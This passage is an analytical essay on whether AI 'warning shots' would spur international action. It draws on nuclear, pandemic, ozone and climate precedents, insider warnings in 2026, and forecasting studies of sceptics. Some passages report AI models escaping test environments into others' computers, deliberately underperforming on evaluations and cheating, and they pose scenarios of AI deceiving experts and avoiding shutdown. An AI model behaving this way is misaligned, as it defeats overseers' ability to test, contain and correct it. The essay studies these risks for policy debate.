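The Option Space post concludes that harm is more likely to lead to an international agreement when five conditions are already in place:

- **Institutional capacity.** A body exists with the expertise and standing to bring countries together and draft a text.
- **Clear attribution.** The evidence of what caused the harm is unambiguous.
- **Transnational harm.** The damage crosses borders, so several countries have a direct stake.
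- **Political alignment.** Governments' interests point the same way strongly enough to overcome rivalry.
- **Available solutions.** Someone has already worked out a technical or legal response.

The table applies these conditions to the four cases. Some of the entries are rough judgements, especially those on politics.

| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
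| Institution | IAEA | IAEA | IAEA | WHO |
| Attribution | Clear | Clear | Clear | Virus clear, origin disputed |
| Harm across borders | None | Severe | Slight | Worldwide |
| Political alignment | Little demand abroad | Strong | Divided | Weak |
| Solution ready | Domestic reforms | Draft guidelines | Conventions already in force | In part |
| International result | No treaty | Two binding conventions in five months | Non-binding plan | Treaty adopted after five years, not yet in force |

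Three Mile Island and Chernobyl are the best evidence for the scheme, because they involved the same industry and the same international agency only seven years apart. Chernobyl met all five conditions, while Three Mile Island did no harm abroad and gave other governments little reason to want a treaty. But Chernobyl was a much larger accident, so the comparison can't show whether the size of the harm mattered more than its reach.

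States adopted a binding treaty after COVID-19 even though there was no agreed origin and governments were not aligned. Those two conditions may therefore affect how quickly states agree, and how much they agree to, more than whether they agree. Fukushima is harder to interpret because the slight harm to other countries fits the scheme, but states had also adopted the obvious treaties 25 years earlier and had less left to negotiate. None of the five conditions accounts for the fact that one warning shot can reduce the demand for action after the next.

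After Chernobyl, governments quickly agreed on measures that helped the nuclear industry to continue, which may disappoint anyone who wants a disaster to stop AI development. Most delegations regarded nuclear power as essential and hoped that the agreements would restore public confidence in it, according to the Los Angeles Times. Blix saw "no mood of dismantling nuclear power" among the IAEA's members.

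The result also depends on what counts as an agreement. SARS, a disease related to COVID-19, killed fewer than 1,000 people in 2002 and 2003. By 2005 WHO members had revised the legally binding International Health Regulations, although they had started work on the revision years before the outbreak. The Option Space post treats this as a change within an existing framework, not a new treaty. If the revision is counted as an agreement, SARS led to more change in international law in two years than COVID-19 did in five.

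The post covers only a few cases, and its selection favours well-documented events that people in AI governance often mention. With five conditions and so few cases, many other explanations would fit equally well. A better test would include disasters that met every condition and led to nothing, and agreements that came without a disaster, such as the treaties on Antarctica and outer space. The post calls its findings "a rough map of what might matter, not a predictive model", which seems right.

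### Deaths are a poor measure

The number of deaths is a poor predictor of the international response in these cases. Chernobyl had killed 31 people by the time states adopted the two conventions, whereas COVID-19 had killed millions before states even agreed to negotiate the Pandemic Agreement. This is partly because states give up little by telling a neighbour about a radiation leak, while the Pandemic Agreement affects who gets vaccines and who pays for them.

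Three Mile Island is a bigger problem for any definition of a warning shot based on the number of deaths. The radiation killed nobody, and the main health effect appears to have been mental distress among nearby residents and plant workers. But the accident made a larger danger salient to the whole country and changed how the government regulated the nuclear industry. It might still meet Hubinger's requirement of obvious, real-world harm, because it destroyed an expensive reactor, but the 140,000 people who left home were responding to what they thought might happen next.

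Perceived danger can also mislead. The radiation dose was tiny, and if some of the utilities that cancelled reactors burned coal instead, the response may have killed more people than the accident did. An event can therefore make a risk salient without doing much harm, but the public may still misjudge the size of the risk, and the response may be a poor one.

### Soares's argument from the pandemic

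Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, used COVID-19 to argue that governments would waste a warning shot about AI. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022), posted under his username eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, he recalled advising people in early 2021 to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. The test was whether the world could ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it.

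Soares thought that restricting gain-of-function research should be much easier than restraining AI. Governments pay for much of the research, and the only force behind it is "half-a-dozen researchers thinking it's cool and might be helpful". AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is more abstract. Yet by October 2022, after a pandemic had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". If governments couldn't restrict this research after a shock like that, Soares saw little reason to expect them to restrain AI.

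The state of American oversight at the time supports this. Gillum and Vogel (2022) described the uproar over a Boston experiment on the omicron variant. The university hadn't thought it needed to consult the responsible federal institute, and both agencies and research institutions were struggling to interpret the government's guidance. The US government had paused funding for some gain-of-function research in 2014, years before the pandemic, and later let the pause lapse. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous research of this kind in China and some other countries, and to suspend it elsewhere until they had a new policy. The order was a step, but it took five years and is far from the global ban Soares had in mind.

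Probably the best reply is Kokotajlo's argument that governments are large and inconsistent, so they can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one. But he called it the only viable reply he had heard and put the remaining hope at perhaps 10%. COVID-19 is a single example, and its weight depends on whether anyone can find cases where governments did better on something at least as hard. Other commenters suggested the slow spread of nuclear weapons, which many more states had strong reasons to want. Chernobyl is another possible case, since Cold War enemies agreed on binding rules within five months, but those rules demanded much less than a halt to AI development would.

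One commenter, Fabian Schimpf, argued that COVID-19 wasn't a fair test because officials generally believed the virus came from animals, so they didn't see it as a warning shot about laboratories. Rob Bensinger answered that governments were also neglecting investment in vaccines, which protect against natural viruses too, and that it takes a much smaller leap to go from a possible laboratory leak to a definite one than from an early AI accident to a hostile superintelligence. Bensinger's answer is strong because it doesn't depend on where the virus came from and it identifies the inference that people would find hardest to make about AI.

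*Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* also drew replies on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter described how a proposal for $30 billion in American pandemic funding was dropped from a larger bill. Its supporters had enough influence to get it onto the agenda but not to protect it from competing interests, and no grassroots campaign backed it. Another commenter, based in Britain, had found pandemic policy easy to influence. These accounts suggest that the failure had ordinary political causes, which better preparation might have changed.

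The record of governments mattered less to Hubinger and the AI researcher Rohin Shah, because they hoped mainly that a warning shot would change the behaviour of AI companies, some of which already took the risk seriously. But a company that slows down after an accident may lose ground to one that doesn't, which is a large part of why people want governments involved.

Another participant, elifland, estimated a 75% chance of at least one warning shot, a 50% chance that people worried about AI would have a good plan ready, a 35% chance that they would have the influence to carry it out, and a 5% chance that the plan would turn a future otherwise heading for disaster into a good one. These multiply to about 0.66%. The figures are quick guesses, but the total is low mostly because elifland doubted that any plan would be enough, and only slightly because a warning shot might not happen.

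### Why people might never blame AI for a pandemic

In *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (August 2026), MIRI researchers explained why, if someone used AI to start a pandemic, investigators might never trace it to AI.

Investigators would first have to establish that someone had made the pathogen. That could be as hard as settling the origin of COVID-19, and scientists still don't know where the 1918 influenza started. After Chernobyl, by contrast, investigators could trace the fallout to one reactor.

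If investigators did find signs of engineering, they would still have to show that AI had made a real difference. A virus designed with a chatbot's advice need not look any different from one that a skilled biologist designed alone. The best evidence would probably be a record of the conversation, held by the company that ran the chatbot. The MIRI researchers give several reasons why this record might never come to light:

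- The company may keep conversations for long only if its software flags them as dangerous. If the safeguards missed the danger and let the chatbot help, they may also have failed to flag the conversation.
- The company might prefer to hide its part in the disaster.
- The attacker could spread the work over several accounts and models, so that no single conversation looked suspicious.
- A careful attacker would avoid monitored services and run a freely available model on a private computer, leaving no record with any company.

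The police might still catch the attacker and find the conversations on a seized computer, but that can take years. In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI didn't publicly identify its suspect, an army scientist, until 2008, after he had died. By the time investigators found that an attacker had used AI, the public might have lost interest and AI companies would have built much more powerful systems.

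Even if people correctly blamed AI, they might not turn against it, because scientists would probably be using AI to develop the vaccine, and governments might respond by spending more on AI to detect and treat disease.

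## Can a warning work when nobody has been harmed?

If AI helped cause a disaster, investigators might never prove it. A warning that didn't depend on a disaster would avoid that problem and give governments more time to act. The treaty that protects the ozone layer is the usual evidence that such a warning can work.

### The hole in the ozone layer

Ozone is a gas that absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light high in the atmosphere. Less ozone would mean more skin cancer. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying ozone. CFCs hardly react with anything, which made them attractive to manufacturers but also lets them last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom is not used up when it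 destroys an ozone molecule, so a single atom can destroy many thousands.

Nobody had yet measured the loss this theory predicted. According to The Option Space, the chemical industry successfully lobbied against regulation for ten years. That slightly understates the theory's effect, since the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978 and governments adopted a convention on the ozone layer in Vienna in March 1985. But the convention set no limits on CFCs, and world production was rising again.

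Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their Antarctic station had fallen by at least a third since the 1960s. NASA scientists then found the same loss in their satellite records, where their software had flagged the low readings as possible errors. Theorists had expected a decline of a few per cent over many decades, and none had predicted a hole over Antarctica. Most people concluded that things were worse than the experts had thought. A sceptic could instead have used the missed prediction against Molina and Rowland, and some scientists suspected unusual winds or the solar cycle.

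In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. They have tightened it several times since. According to The Option Space, the world has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

Much of the work towards a treaty was done before anyone knew about the ozone hole. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) had spent years bringing governments together, and the Vienna convention gave them a framework to which they could add a protocol. The Option Space also stresses that DuPont, the largest CFC maker, came to support regulation because it had developed profitable substitutes. "Developed" may be too strong, since DuPont had shelved much of this research around 1980 and needed regulation to create a market for the substitutes, which cost more. Still, substitutes were possible,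 and DuPont, which knew most about them, stood to gain. The Reagan administration, which generally disliked regulation, then pushed for a strong treaty, partly because the evidence had convinced George Shultz, the secretary of state.

One of the five conditions from the post was only half met. When governments adopted the protocol, scientists still disagreed about what had caused the hole. Results from an aircraft expedition that firmly tied the hole to chlorine came out about two weeks later. Governments acted on a well-supported theory and an alarming measurement before anyone had proved that the two were connected.

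It is hard to say whether the ozone hole was a communicated risk or a harm already under way. CFCs had already damaged the atmosphere, so Farman was reporting more than a forecast. But the hole opened over a continent where almost nobody lives, and no doctor could point to a patient whose cancer it had caused. People couldn't see or feel it, and knew about it only because scientists had measured it and told them.

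This makes the case a weaker precedent for AI than it first appears. From 1974 to 1985, scientists had only an argument, and the result was a ban on spray cans and a convention that set no limits.

### James Hansen's testimony

On 23 June 1988 James Hansen, who directed a NASA climate institute in New York, told a US Senate committee that he was 99% confident that the planet's recent warming was not a natural fluctuation. He was also highly confident that the greenhouse effect was responsible. *The New York Times* put the story on its front page.

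Hansen had given senators much the same message the previous November, and few people had noticed. When he spoke again in June 1988, the country was in a severe drought and Washington was extremely hot. The speaker was the same and the evidence had changed little, so the weather, which nobody planning a warning can control, probably explains much of the difference in attention.

The attention lasted, but action came slowly. Later that year, governments set up an international panel to assess climate science, though they were already planning it. In 1992 they adopted a climate convention with no binding cuts in emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for richer countries, but the United States never ratified it. The world now emits over 50% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than it did when Hansen spoke.

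Hansen and Farman both reported findings, so the quality of their warnings can't explain why the results were so different. A few companies made most CFCs and could sell something else, while coal, oil and gas supplied most of the world's energy. As with CFCs, only a handful of companies lead AI development, but none has a safer product that could replace the one it is racing to build.

### Two statements and a book

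The first prominent public warnings of the current period came a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. No leading company paused, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

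In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement proposed no specific policy, which made it easier for rivals to sign together but gave governments nothing to adopt. In September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament, so it at least gave politicians a respectable way to express an idea that had sounded eccentric.

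Neither text contained a new finding, and both appeared while ChatGPT was already in the news, so their effect on the public is hard to isolate. The best available measure is a question YouGov has asked since 2023. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about this possibility rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Many things besides warnings happened in those years, but if people were simply responding to the arguments, one would expect some movement in both groups. Who is speaking, and which party seems to agree, may matter more than the arguments.

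Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, is close to a test of Donald Hobson's suggestion that a book could serve as a warning shot. They argue that engineers grow AI systems through training and do not choose the systems' goals directly, so a superintelligent system would almost certainly want things its makers never intended. They expect that it would then use up what humans need to live, without malice. They want an international ban on building such systems, with monitoring of the specialised chips that training requires.

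The book became a bestseller, but there is little sign that it came near Daniel Kokotajlo's threshold of converting more than half of the sceptics. The flat line among conservatives is evidence that it did not, at least among the general public. Its influence on policy is also hard to find. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, close to what Yudkowsky and Soares had proposed, but he cited "the very people building this technology" as his authority. Books can also work indirectly, by preparing readers to take the next event seriously, and that effect would be hard to detect in a poll.

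### The insiders' warnings of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives", and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *‘Gambling with our lives’*, Huamani (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, far more than any book about AI has reached.

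Coxon's argument was more careful than his most quoted lines. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, but he didn't accuse them of faking it. Researchers see the danger but carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop. Coxon thought private companies should not make that decision alone.

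Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right. Hubinger personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". This statement wasn't a warning shot by Hubinger's 2020 definition, which requires real-world harm.

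On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that he had become convinced over the previous few months that the risks required "even more prudence". He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the call. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had already petitioned the US government to help control the pace of automated AI development.

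In July, before these warnings, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' computers, and Meta reported a similar case in August. ABC News adds that people had switched off some guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic tests. The insiders were interpreting events that the public had already heard about, much as Hansen was when he spoke during a drought.

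Congress reacted quickly but did very little. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) counts dozens of members who called for urgent action, mostly Democrats but also some Republicans. Their proposals included a compulsory "kill switch" in AI systems, a select committee, a special session and the Sanders bill. Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent. The House had four more session days before the November elections, and the speaker planned to spend some of them on a narrow bill on data centres. President Trump has opposed slowing AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage.

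A second wave followed on 24 November, eleven weeks after Coxon's resignation. Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared their most powerful models could not be released safely. Legislators were still calling for legislation, and *Democrats sound alarm on AI, call for action after Axios reporting* (Mills, 2026) describes four senators' responses. Mark Kelly wanted independent examiners inside the companies, Sanders again wanted a pause, and Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put the matter off until the next year.

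In Kingdon's terms, the problem was on the agenda, but supporters had not settled on a solution and the people who controlled the timetable weren't interested. In 1987 the ozone negotiators had a framework to build on and a powerful government that wanted a strong treaty.

Public opinion looks more favourable to the warnings. Futurism's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) describes a September 2026 Politico poll of over 2,000 adults. About two thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Trump's. Some 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify pausing development. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% thought AI was moving too fast and about eight in ten considered it very or extremely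 important for the government to keep AI under human control.

These numbers are high, but each comes from a single poll taken after the warnings began, so they can't show how many people changed their minds because of the insiders. The answers also depend on the question. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In an Economist/YouGov poll from the same month, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans said the risks were very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*. Two thirds of the public can therefore accept that extinction is possible while far fewer treat it as urgent.

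### What makes a warning credible

A listener who can't check a warning directly has to judge it by other signs. New evidence is the most useful of these, and Coxon offered hardly any about the technology itself. He reported his colleagues' beliefs, which was still informative because outsiders could reasonably have suspected that researchers only half believed the frightening statements they signed. Hubinger gave something more valuable, an account of the state of the work from the person responsible for it.

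Expertise helps less than one might expect. A researcher who trains large models knows far more than a senator about how they behave, but nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction. Hubinger was clear that the 10% figure was a personal estimate. The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) printed a summary that attributed it to Anthropic, which gave it an authority Hubinger had not claimed. Extreme predictions can also damage an expert's credibility. One senior Democrat told Solender that people who bring such forecasts to Congress usually hurt their own standing, and that Coxon was wrong.

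Listeners also consider what the speaker gives up by giving a warning. Coxon gave up his job and his shares in the company, which is hard to explain if he didn't mean what he said, although he had been at Anthropic for only four months. A chief executive who asks the whole industry to slow down risks less, because the company gives up little unless everyone agrees. Slowing down alone would be stronger evidence that the warning was sincere. In February, Anthropic instead removed from its safety policy a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks.

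Agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic should count for a lot, since they compete for the same customers and rarely have reason to help each other. But all AI companies benefit if investors believe that the technology is about to become enormously powerful, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if one of them stood to lose from it. DuPont's change of side had the same weakness, because the company hoped to sell the substitutes. That hardly mattered, because anyone could look at the ozone measurements.

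### The objection that danger sells

Some critics think the warnings are a form of advertising, since a company that says its product could end the world is also saying that the product is extremely powerful. When Amodei published a 38-page essay on AI risks in January 2026, Quartz described the warning as "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". By September, Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public. Rules strict enough to address the risks the companies warn about might also be too expensive for smaller competitors to follow.

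Companies don't normally behave like this. CFC makers spent a decade disputing that their product was dangerous, and tobacco and oil companies did much the same. But the comparison is limited, because destroying ozone doesn't make a gas better at cooling a refrigerator. In AI, the same ability can make a system both frightening and valuable. A model that can break into almost any computer is dangerous, but it is also very valuable to a bank that wants to find the holes in its own defences.

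The best evidence against the marketing charge is what the insiders said. A company might promote a model by hinting that it is dangerously clever, but it would not choose to announce, shortly before a share sale, that it has no plan for controlling its future products. Coxon denied that his fears were a "marketing stunt", and he had given up the shares that such a stunt would have made more valuable. Bengio, who had no AI company to promote when he signed the 2023 texts, had voiced similar fears. None of this rules out mixed motives, especially among executives, but a self-interested warning can still be true. The public seems to have reached a similar view, since only 26% of respondents in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt.

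### Arguments and findings

The Option Space's broad definition includes communicated risk but doesn't specify whether the communicator must have discovered anything. If an argument alone is enough, there have been warning shots about AI for 75 years. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning within the decade. Hardly anyone in government reacted, so a definition based on salience would exclude these warnings, but only because they had so little effect.

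Requiring a new finding would exclude the 2023 letter, the extinction statement and the book, but keep the ozone hole and probably Hansen's testimony. This fits the ordinary sense of an event better, since anyone can repeat an argument at any time. But findings don't reliably attract attention either. The Option Space notes that researchers have published evidence of AI systems deliberately underperforming on tests of their abilities and cheating to reach their goals, and that no international action followed. Coxon reached far more people while revealing much less about the technology.

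Coxon's case suggests a middle position. His argument was old, but it was news that someone with his job believed it strongly enough to leave. An argument can therefore work as a warning shot when the audience learns something new from who makes it or what that person gives up. Such a warning lasts only as long as people trust the speaker. NASA didn't have to trust Farman, because it could check his readings against data from its own satellite.

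## What can a demonstration of capability show about danger?

Anyone with a web browser could find out for themselves what ChatGPT could do. They didn't need to trust a scientist's instruments or guess at a company's motives. But they were checking an ability, whereas a warning shot has to draw attention to a danger. To get from one to the other, a viewer has to reason roughly as follows:

1. This system can do X.
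2. I thought X was a long way off.
3. Other abilities that I thought were a long way off, including dangerous ones, may therefore be close.
4. So there is a risk that somebody needs to manage.

The demonstration supplies only the first step. The second depends on what the viewer thought was hard for a computer, and a child who has always talked to a smart speaker may never have thought conversation was. The third depends on how the viewer thinks different abilities are related. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, anyone who regarded chess as the highest form of human intelligence had reason to expect machines to overtake people at everything else soon. But Deep Blue could only play chess. The fourth step requires a belief that powerful AI is hard to control or easy to misuse. Without that belief, a viewer can accept the first three steps and see AI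 as a good investment rather than a danger.

After a demonstration in which everything went well, people have to work out that something could go wrong, whereas after a disaster they already know this and have to work out how much worse things could get.

### Why ChatGPT alarmed Holly Elmore

Holly Elmore has described going through all four steps almost at once. She thinks a real warning shot has to jolt people immediately, before anyone explains it to them. She argues that ChatGPT could do that because almost everyone believed computers couldn't talk like that. Many had never put this belief into words, but they felt that it was wrong when they saw a computer hold a conversation.

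Elmore knew the long argument among linguists and computer scientists about whether a machine could ever use language as people do. Many linguists would have said that programmers had to build in some universal grammar, a basic structure shared by all human languages. Elmore knew that nobody had done this for ChatGPT. She reasoned that if a model could learn language from text and computing power alone, it could probably learn much of the rest of thinking in the same way. In that case, she thought, building a dangerous superintelligence would take far fewer new inventions than she had assumed. She concluded that AI more capable than humans would arrive in her lifetime, left her job in another field, and within months founded the campaign group PauseAI US.

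Elmore gives ChatGPT little credit for this. "Most of the action happened beforehand in my head," she writes. She had spent years working out what one ability would imply about others, how long regulation would take, and who was already working on the problem. She calls these dominoes, and ChatGPT knocked over the first. For someone who hasn't set up the rest, she says, the same surprise knocks over only one.

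She claims that nearly everyone was ready to be surprised by ChatGPT, which makes it sound like a warning shot for the whole public. But she also claims that surprise turns into alarm only in people who have already done a lot of thinking, and that few people had in 2022. If both claims are right, ChatGPT surprised nearly everyone but warned only a small group.

Elmore's boldest inference was the third step, from language to thinking in general. A linguist could have objected in 2022 that predicting words is a separate skill from reasoning, as playing chess had turned out to be. Progress since then has mostly supported her inference. That makes her a good forecaster, but it doesn't show that other viewers could have drawn the same conclusion from what they saw on their screens.

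Because of the second claim, Elmore advises campaigners to give people a general picture of why AI is dangerous before anything happens. She thinks detailed scenarios are riskier because listeners mistake them for predictions and then fail to recognise a danger that takes another form.

### Sputnik and DeepSeek

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik 1 into orbit. It was an 84-kilogram metal ball with a radio transmitter that beeped. Rear Admiral Rawson Bennett, the US Navy's head of research, dismissed it as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch".

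The American public was much more impressed. Most people had been vaguely aware that the Soviet Union had a hydrogen bomb and had tested a long-range missile that August, but neither fact had affected them much. Sputnik made people connect the two, because a rocket that could reach orbit could probably carry a nuclear warhead to an American city. Sputnik had a great advantage over ChatGPT as a demonstration of danger. Its audience already feared the Soviet Union and its bombs, so hardly anyone needed help with the later steps in reasoning from the capability to the danger.

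The United States responded to Sputnik by competing. In 1958 Congress created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion for education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had more than tripled. Part of the alarm was mistaken. American politicians warned for the next few years of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, until spy satellites showed that the United States was ahead. The two countries did not agree to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit until 1967, when both had been launching rockets for a decade.

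People made the same comparison in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. The model worked through problems step by step and came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek had reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model R1 was built on. On 27 January the chip-maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry, and Sam Altman promised to bring forward some of OpenAI's releases.

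R1 surprised people about what a Chinese company could do cheaply, and many of them concluded that the danger was losing to China. Some governments treated the product itself as a risk. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app and Australia banned it from official devices, but they worried about data and security, and hardly at all about AI escaping human control.

Both reactions make sense because Sputnik did what Soviet engineers wanted, and R1 did roughly what DeepSeek wanted. When a powerful machine does what its owner wants, everyone else has an obvious reason to want one too. An owner who can't control the machine has a reason to hold back. ChatGPT made things up, but it mostly worked as intended, so on this reading it was closer to an advertisement for AI than a warning about it.

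That reading is probably right about most investors and rival companies. It is less convincing as a general rule, because one event can have both effects. ChatGPT led some people to start companies and Elmore to campaign against them. The Cold War also makes Sputnik an extreme case. A satellite from a friendly country would have frightened fewer Americans, and ChatGPT came from an American company.

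### What would change a sceptic's mind?

Argument alone seems to do little to change the minds of people who lack Elmore's dominoes. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent record of predicting events, debated threats to humanity for four months. Both sides had incentives to be persuasive, but neither materially changed the other's views.

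The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, tried again with a smaller group in April and May 2023. This time it asked what the participants would have to see by 2030 to change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Over eight weeks the typical sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting, debating online and talking with the other side on video calls, while the typical concerned participant spent 31.

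Every participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic began at 0.10% and the median concerned participant at 25%. They then estimated how likely various events were by 2030, and what chance of catastrophe they would give if each event happened. They spent about ten minutes on most of these forecasts and about an hour on a few that looked especially informative. The table gives the median answers for some of these forecasts.

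| Event by 2030 | Time spent | Sceptics' chance of the event | Sceptics' risk estimate if it happens | Concerned group's risk estimate if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 10 minutes | 70% | 0.12% | 25% |
| AI solves one of several famous problems in mathematics | 10 minutes | 20% | 0.12% | 20% |
| A robot assembles a complex model car from written instructions | 10 minutes | 5% | 0.20% | 25% |
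| AI shows it can keep deceiving human experts | 10 minutes | 5% | 0.22% | 18% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 10 minutes | 1% | 0.25% | 20% |
| The same finding, worded slightly differently | 1 hour | 1% | 1.0% | 25% |
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 10 minutes | 3% | 0.25% | 32% |
| Two AI disasters, the second with at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage | 10 minutes | 0.2% | 0.32% | 37% |
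| The same two disasters | 1 hour | 0.25% | 1.3% | 17% |

Charbel-Raphaël cited the study as showing that the evaluators' finding would move sceptics to 1% but escalating disasters would move them only to 0.25%. These figures show that the comparison is mistaken. The 0.25% is the sceptics' answer for the single, smaller disaster, and they had ten minutes for that question but an hour for the one that produced the 1%. When they had the same amount of time for both questions, the finding and the escalating disasters moved them by similar amounts. For this group, at least, a demonstration that harmed nobody could change estimates nearly as much as disasters that caused 100,000 deaths.

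The sceptics' answers depended more on how long they thought about a question than on whether it described deaths. With the extra time, their answers to both questions quadrupled, which suggests that the ten-minute figures are little more than first reactions.

The sceptics' responses in the table fit the second step of the inference, in which the viewer has to be surprised. The model car moved them almost as much as the deception of experts, and they had given each a 5% chance. A robot that can follow assembly instructions isn't obviously dangerous, so the table doesn't show that sceptics respond only to dangerous behaviour. Code and mathematics barely moved them. They already expected AI to write good code, so seeing it would have taught them nothing. Nobody made one-hour forecasts about the car or the code, so the study can't show whether danger would have mattered more after longer thought.

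A consistent sceptic should also expect large increases in their estimate to be rare, because their present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. For the median sceptic, a 1% chance of rising to 1.0% and a 99% chance of ending at 0.10% average out at about 0.11%, close to where they started. A sceptic who thought there was an even chance of soon being at 1% should already be at 0.5% or more.

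The two groups also disagreed about what the evaluators' finding would mean. The sceptics moved from 0.1% to 1%, in effect treating the finding as about ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that wasn't. Evidence that strong would move someone from 25% to about 77%, but the median concerned participant stayed at 25%. Some in that group would have been more worried, because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner than they had thought. Others would have been relieved that evaluators had caught it in time and that governments might respond.

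One sceptic, whom the researchers call James, explained why the finding might not alarm him much. The AI might only barely pass all three tests. The question didn't require it to be loose in the world, to harm anyone or to be able to improve itself, and the discovery would probably make people work harder on safeguards. These objections are sensible, but a determined sceptic could raise them against almost any demonstration. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement on LessWrong complained that one criterion was unclear. It could mean either keeping spare copies running or breaking into secured computing clusters, which would take a team of human engineers.

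### How far to trust these answers

There were only 22 participants, and they were guessing how they would react to events that hadn't happened. If the two escalating disasters occurred, one concerned participant would have put the chance of extinction at 90% and another at 6%. The concerned group's median fell from 37% to 17% when they had an hour to think. That is lower than their estimate before they considered the disasters, presumably because some of them expected disasters on that scale to force governments to act.

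There is also evidence that participants misjudged themselves. The concerned ones mostly said that particular government policies wouldn't change their estimates much, yet six of the 11 lowered their estimates during the project, and three of those six gave the new political attention to AI as their reason. Forecasts about real reactions to real events would be more useful, and the Forecasting Research Institute may eventually have them. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a 2026 survey that asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public about the chances of an AI catastrophe and of smaller harmful events.

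The sceptics were also unusual, because the researchers chose them partly for the quality of their reasoning and they were willing to spend 80 hours on the subject. A minister with little time might respond less than they did to an evaluator's report and more to a hundred thousand deaths. The sceptics cannot be dismissed as poor forecasters either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025.

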